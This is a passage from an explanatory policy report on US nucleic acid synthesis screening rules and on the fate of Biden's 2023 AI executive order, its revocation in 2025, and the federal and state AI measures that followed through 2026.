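Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not itself withdraw the framework. On 5 May, nine days after the funding condition was due to start, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The health department's preparedness office posted a notice of the coming change on its page about the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but had no new text. The Arms Control Association complained in *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* that Trump had created uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight.

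The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers with robust screening, and for enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. It also proposed that suppliers share information about potentially malicious customers. That month the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly criticized Biden's approach in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), arguing that self-attestation had allowed "dangerous gaps" and asking for outside testing of suppliers under realistic pressure.

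OSTP's deadline passed on 3 August 2025. The White House published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, compared it with the 2024 framework in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The main changes were these:

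| | Framework of 2024 | National policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | The supplier's own attestation | NIST verifies screening systems and tests suppliers |
| Length | Each 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Reporting | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |
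| Benchtop machines | Rules for their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited offline use |

According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, and suppliers must keep screening records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, with full operation in October 2027, so as of early December 2026 it is too early to know how well the new system works.

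The new policy kept Biden's condition on federal research money but replaced the unsupported attestation, the weakest part of his approach. Wang reported that Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding," so if the money does not come, suppliers could be required to undergo verification when there are too few people to carry it out.

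### Does screening work, and whom does it miss?

The oldest complaint about American screening is that it is voluntary. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) noted that many American suppliers screened anyway, but some in the United States and many abroad did not, to save money. Companies that screened therefore had higher costs than those that didn't. Grant conditions reduce that disadvantage by directing federally funded customers to companies that screen, but they have much less influence on a supplier whose customers are all privately funded.

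Supporters hope suppliers will find it simpler to screen everybody. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* he hoped the 2026 policy would push companies in that direction and thought it would make misuse harder. The policy also encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for enforcing this. A funding condition does not cover terrorists, the order's main concern, because they are unlikely to have federal research grants. The condition's protective value depends almost entirely on whether suppliers extend screening to customers without federal grants.

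Screening is also uneven abroad. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, found that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, were not explicitly required to screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, was more hopeful that American rules could help, since foreign companies that want American customers might adopt the standards without a treaty. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for small suppliers that sell only at home.

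Few published studies measure how well screening finds dangerous sequences. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that several screening programs had missed many harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After updates, the programs caught on average about 97 percent of the designs the team thought most likely to work. The team did not make the redesigned proteins, so it could not say how many would have been dangerous. It also tested only the software, not how carefully companies investigate a customer after an alert.

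CSIS had already judged that screening based on lists of known threats would probably fail to detect some AI-generated agents over time. Writing for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening work, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian welcomed the November policy in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), but said advances in AI and biology meant that many current methods might be inadequate without updates. Their goals for 2030 are that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium had asked for regular updates to the standards. The 2026 policy calls for a review at least every four years, which looks slow given the pace of AI, though NIST can update its list of sequences between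 reviews.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that screening covers only one route to a dangerous pathogen, and that the new rules for benchtop machines don't apply to those already in laboratories. She supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones.

Only Congress can readily extend the duty to every American seller. Large DNA companies support such a law, which is unusual for an industry facing regulation but sensible, since their cheaper competitors would have to bear the same costs. In *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, Franz (2026) backed the bipartisan Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter, which Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology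 News covered in *Open Letter* (2026).

By November 2026, both chambers had bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into a law covering all suppliers, with binding Commerce Department rules within a year and NIST tests that include AI-designed sequences. It hopes the law will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire and would have to be reintroduced.

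## Agency deadlines, the revocation of January 2025, and what remained

On 30 October 2024, a year after Biden signed the order, his administration announced in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had finished every task due in the first year, more than one hundred in all, on schedule. Officials had made the same claim at 90, 150, 180 and 270 days.

### The record on deadlines

Two outside bodies checked parts of this record. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) divided the order into 150 requirements, searched for public evidence on each, and published the results in *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, chose 13 requirements, asked agencies for their documents, and reported its findings in *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024).

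| Date in 2024 | White House claim | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January (day 90) | All 90-day actions complete | Stanford HAI confirmed 11 of 21 |
| 28 March (day 150) | All 150-day actions complete | GAO confirmed all 13 it chose, which were due by the end of March |
| 29 April (day 180) | All 180-day actions complete | Stanford HAI confirmed 49 of 69 |
| 26 July (day 270) | All 270-day actions complete | None from either body |
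| 30 October (one year) | Every first-year action complete | None from either body |

Stanford's numbers are a minimum, because Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) counted a requirement as implemented only if there was evidence apart from the White House's own summary. Of the ten requirements it could not confirm at day 90, eight were in progress and the other two lacked conclusive evidence. The White House said, for example, that the Department of Transportation had set up a working group on AI, but Stanford found no other evidence of it. Some of the secrecy was reasonable, since a list of the ways AI could endanger the power grid might help an attacker. The paper also judged the administration to be far more open than its predecessors were about earlier AI orders.

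GAO's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The auditors picked requirements with clear deliverables, and two of the 13 required an agency only to "consider" something, such as a special hiring authority. They also counted work as done if agencies had finished it by June 2024, even if it was late. The General Services Administration issued the final version of its framework for approving new cloud technologies, including AI tools, on 27 June, five months after its deadline. In January, when the framework was still a draft, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) had declared all the 90-day actions complete.

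The White House's July announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), also counted unfinished work as complete. Its list included safety guidelines that were open for public comment and a report that the Commerce Department would "soon release." Agencies worked quickly by government standards, but some of the work reported as "on schedule" had only reached the draft stage.

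Most of the finished tasks produced reports, plans, or nonbinding guidance, but a smaller number changed what people did. By October 2024 a pilot program had given more than 150 research teams access to computing power and other AI resources, and the government had hired over 250 AI specialists. The White House also counted two health department regulations among the results, one requiring transparency about algorithms in certified medical software and one requiring health providers to look for discrimination in the AI tools they use. Both were based on statutes, so revoking an executive order could not repeal them.

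### NIST's guidance and the AI Safety Institute

In July 2024 NIST published final, voluntary guidance on the risks of generative AI and on secure software development for large models. Biden had also given NIST 270 days to establish guidelines for red-team testing, but for these it had only a draft on preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models. A second draft followed in January 2025, days before Trump took office. Without final guidelines, companies continued to report whatever tests they had chosen to run.

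The U.S. AI Safety Institute had more practical effect, although the order never mentioned it. Vice President Harris announced the institute two days after the signing, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST to help carry out the order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major models before release. By late October it had completed one such test, according to the Commerce Department, and had gathered about 280 organizations into a research consortium. Government staff could now examine a model themselves instead of reading a company's account of it, but only with the company's consent.

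### The memo on agencies' own use of AI

The order changed the government's own binding duties more than anyone else's. On 28 March 2024, the 150-day deadline, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-24-10. It required each agency to name a chief AI officer and to apply minimum safeguards wherever AI could affect people's rights or safety. For instance, before using a system to help decide who receives a benefit, an agency had to assess its likely effects and test it in realistic conditions. It also had to monitor the system while it was in use. An agency that could not meet the requirements by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it obtained a waiver or an extension.

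The safeguards had therefore applied for only seven weeks when Trump revoked the order, too little time to show whether they prevented bad decisions. The evidence on administrative steps is better. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), published three days before the revocation, examined whether agencies had appointed AI officers, published compliance plans and budgeted for the work. The researchers saw significant progress in organizing AI leadership but thought consistent compliance still depended on attention from senior officials. A companion memo, M-24-18, which set rules for buying AI, came out in October 2024 and had even less time to work.

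### The report on open model weights

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency received hundreds of comments during the public consultation Biden ordered on open-weight AI models. It published its report on 30 July 2024, four days after the deadline. The order required only that the president receive the report by the deadline, so the department may have met it.

The agency advised against restricting open weights for the moment. It considered how much risk they added beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other existing tools, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance which signs of danger would matter, and keep the ability to act if those signs appeared.

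The advice didn't require developers to change anything, but it mattered because a recommendation to restrict open weights could have led to export controls or legislation. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to release open models.

### The proposal on cloud providers' foreign customers

A foreign group that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them from an American cloud company. Section 4.2(c) of the order therefore directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring those companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department published the proposed rule on 29 January 2024.

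The draft combined instructions from two presidents. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump had ordered rules to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden added the reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. Both relied on emergency economic powers, not on the Defense Production Act. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an American provider would have had to:

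- collect every new customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses
- verify the identity of foreign customers and of foreign individuals who controlled an account or owned at least 25 percent of the customer
- make its foreign resellers run similar checks
- tell the department about any transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a covered model, including transactions through resellers

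Under the draft, a provider could not have avoided reporting by deliberately ignoring the facts, because "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from such conduct. The Secretary of Commerce would also have been able to restrict or ban accounts connected with malicious foreign users.

The definition of a covered model was loose. It included models that could help with "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access) or with spreading disinformation, and most capable chatbots can do both. The department planned to narrow it by publishing technical conditions. Until then, Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster fast enough that it also had to be reported.

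The department had first asked for views on the identity checks in 2021 and received 21 comments. Commenters generally supported the checks, but most expected the rules to be a burden. Some said skilled attackers would get around the checks, and others feared that the power to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. The AI reports posed another difficulty because a cloud company can usually see how many chips a customer rents but not what the customer computes on them. The department tried to reduce the burden by letting each provider design its own checks, offering exemptions to those with good security practices, and allowing a year to comply after a final rule.

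No final rule seems to have followed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the draft as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. Trump's revocation removed Biden's instruction on AI training but left in place Trump's own 2021 order on identity checks.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the concern about rented chips with an interim final rule, which takes effect without waiting for public comments. BIS explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export controls through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a license requirement for advanced chips in data centers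 that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The 2024 draft would have covered customers from every foreign country, but it would have required only a report on their AI training and reserved restrictions for accounts connected with malicious activity. Trump's rule covers customers from far fewer countries, but it requires a license even if nobody suspects the customer of malicious activity.

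### The revocation and the reasons for it

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, calling it "dangerous" and saying that it "hinders AI innovation" and imposes "radical left-wing ideas," in a passage quoted by the software consultancy Software Improvement Group. Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders and gave no separate reason for including the one on AI.

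Trump explained the revocation three days later in an order published in the Federal Register (2025), writing that existing policies were barriers to innovation and that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas." In a fact sheet the same day, the White House called Biden's requirements for companies unnecessarily burdensome.

In his January 23 order, Trump told three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with a policy of American AI dominance. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those items, as the law allowed. Everything else stayed in place. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days and gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memos.

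The order had done little by then to support the complaint about burdens. The reporting duty reached a handful of very large companies, and the two rules that might have added regular paperwork were still drafts. The only documents Trump named for revision were the OMB memos, which bound federal agencies. The complaint had more basis as a worry about the future, because BIS was close to making the reports permanent and other agencies had been asked to consider turning voluntary guidance into requirements. As for ideology, Biden had made equity and civil rights one of the order's eight principles, but he did not tell developers what opinions their models should express.

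Defenders of the order replied that much of its work would outlast it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that agencies had already written their reports and that anyone could build on them. She was right about the reports, but the company disclosures depended on the government continuing to request them.

### What the Trump administration kept, replaced or dropped

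OMB replaced both of its Biden-era AI memos on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline, with M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. GAO described the new memos' purpose as speeding up both. Much of Biden's structure survived, including chief AI officers, public lists of AI uses, and testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" systems. Agencies got another year to comply. OMB dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. It could not easily have stopped issuing guidance on agencies' use of AI, because Congress had required it in a 2020 law that Trump had signed.

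In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also took on new work, including evaluating foreign models and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

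NIST's published guidance remained voluntary. The AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's main framework for managing AI risk.

Trump ended the instruction to collect company reports, and there is no public sign that BIS has sent another survey like the one it sent in January 2024.

**The 10^26 threshold.** A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the "AI diffusion rule," which required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. BIS changed some of the chip-licensing requirements again in November 2026, so the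 2025 rule may have changed since.

The threshold has a more secure basis in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total, which BIS had left unclear in its draft. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety frameworks, and developers of frontier models must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same computing threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report, starting in January 2027. Both laws require developers to make some information public, which Biden's order did not.

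### Whether the Defense Production Act is still available

Trump's revocation of the order ended Biden's use of the Defense Production Act but left the act itself in force. Early in 2026, the Pentagon threatened to invoke it against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of the company's models.

The power to demand information under section 705, however, expires unless Congress renews it. When Biden signed the order, the power was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. It is uncertain whether the power has been in force since then. If Congress has not extended it again, a president would need new legislation or a different statute to repeat the 2024 survey.

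### The reporting duty and the federal measures of 2026

By the end of 2026, the Trump administration was more deeply involved in the release of AI models than Biden's had been, though it used different legal means.

| Measure | Who must do what | Authority | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2024 | Developers and cluster owners above the thresholds report to the Commerce Department | Defense Production Act | Yes, until the revocation |
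| Trump's order of June 2026 | Developers are asked to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | The president's power to direct agencies | No |
| Action against Anthropic, June 2026 | Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models | Export controls | Yes |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December | The companies' signed commitments | No |

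Trump's June order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the two models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal affairs site Lawfare in October 2026, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. That seems to describe the pressure on companies accurately, because a developer may legally decline to share a model early but now knows that the government can take a released model off the market.

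The reporting requirement under Biden's order did not let officials stop a model's release, but its thresholds were public, and companies could comment on the proposed rule before it became binding. The 2026 arrangement is harder to examine. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework.

The September accord is closer to the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023, though it sets deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
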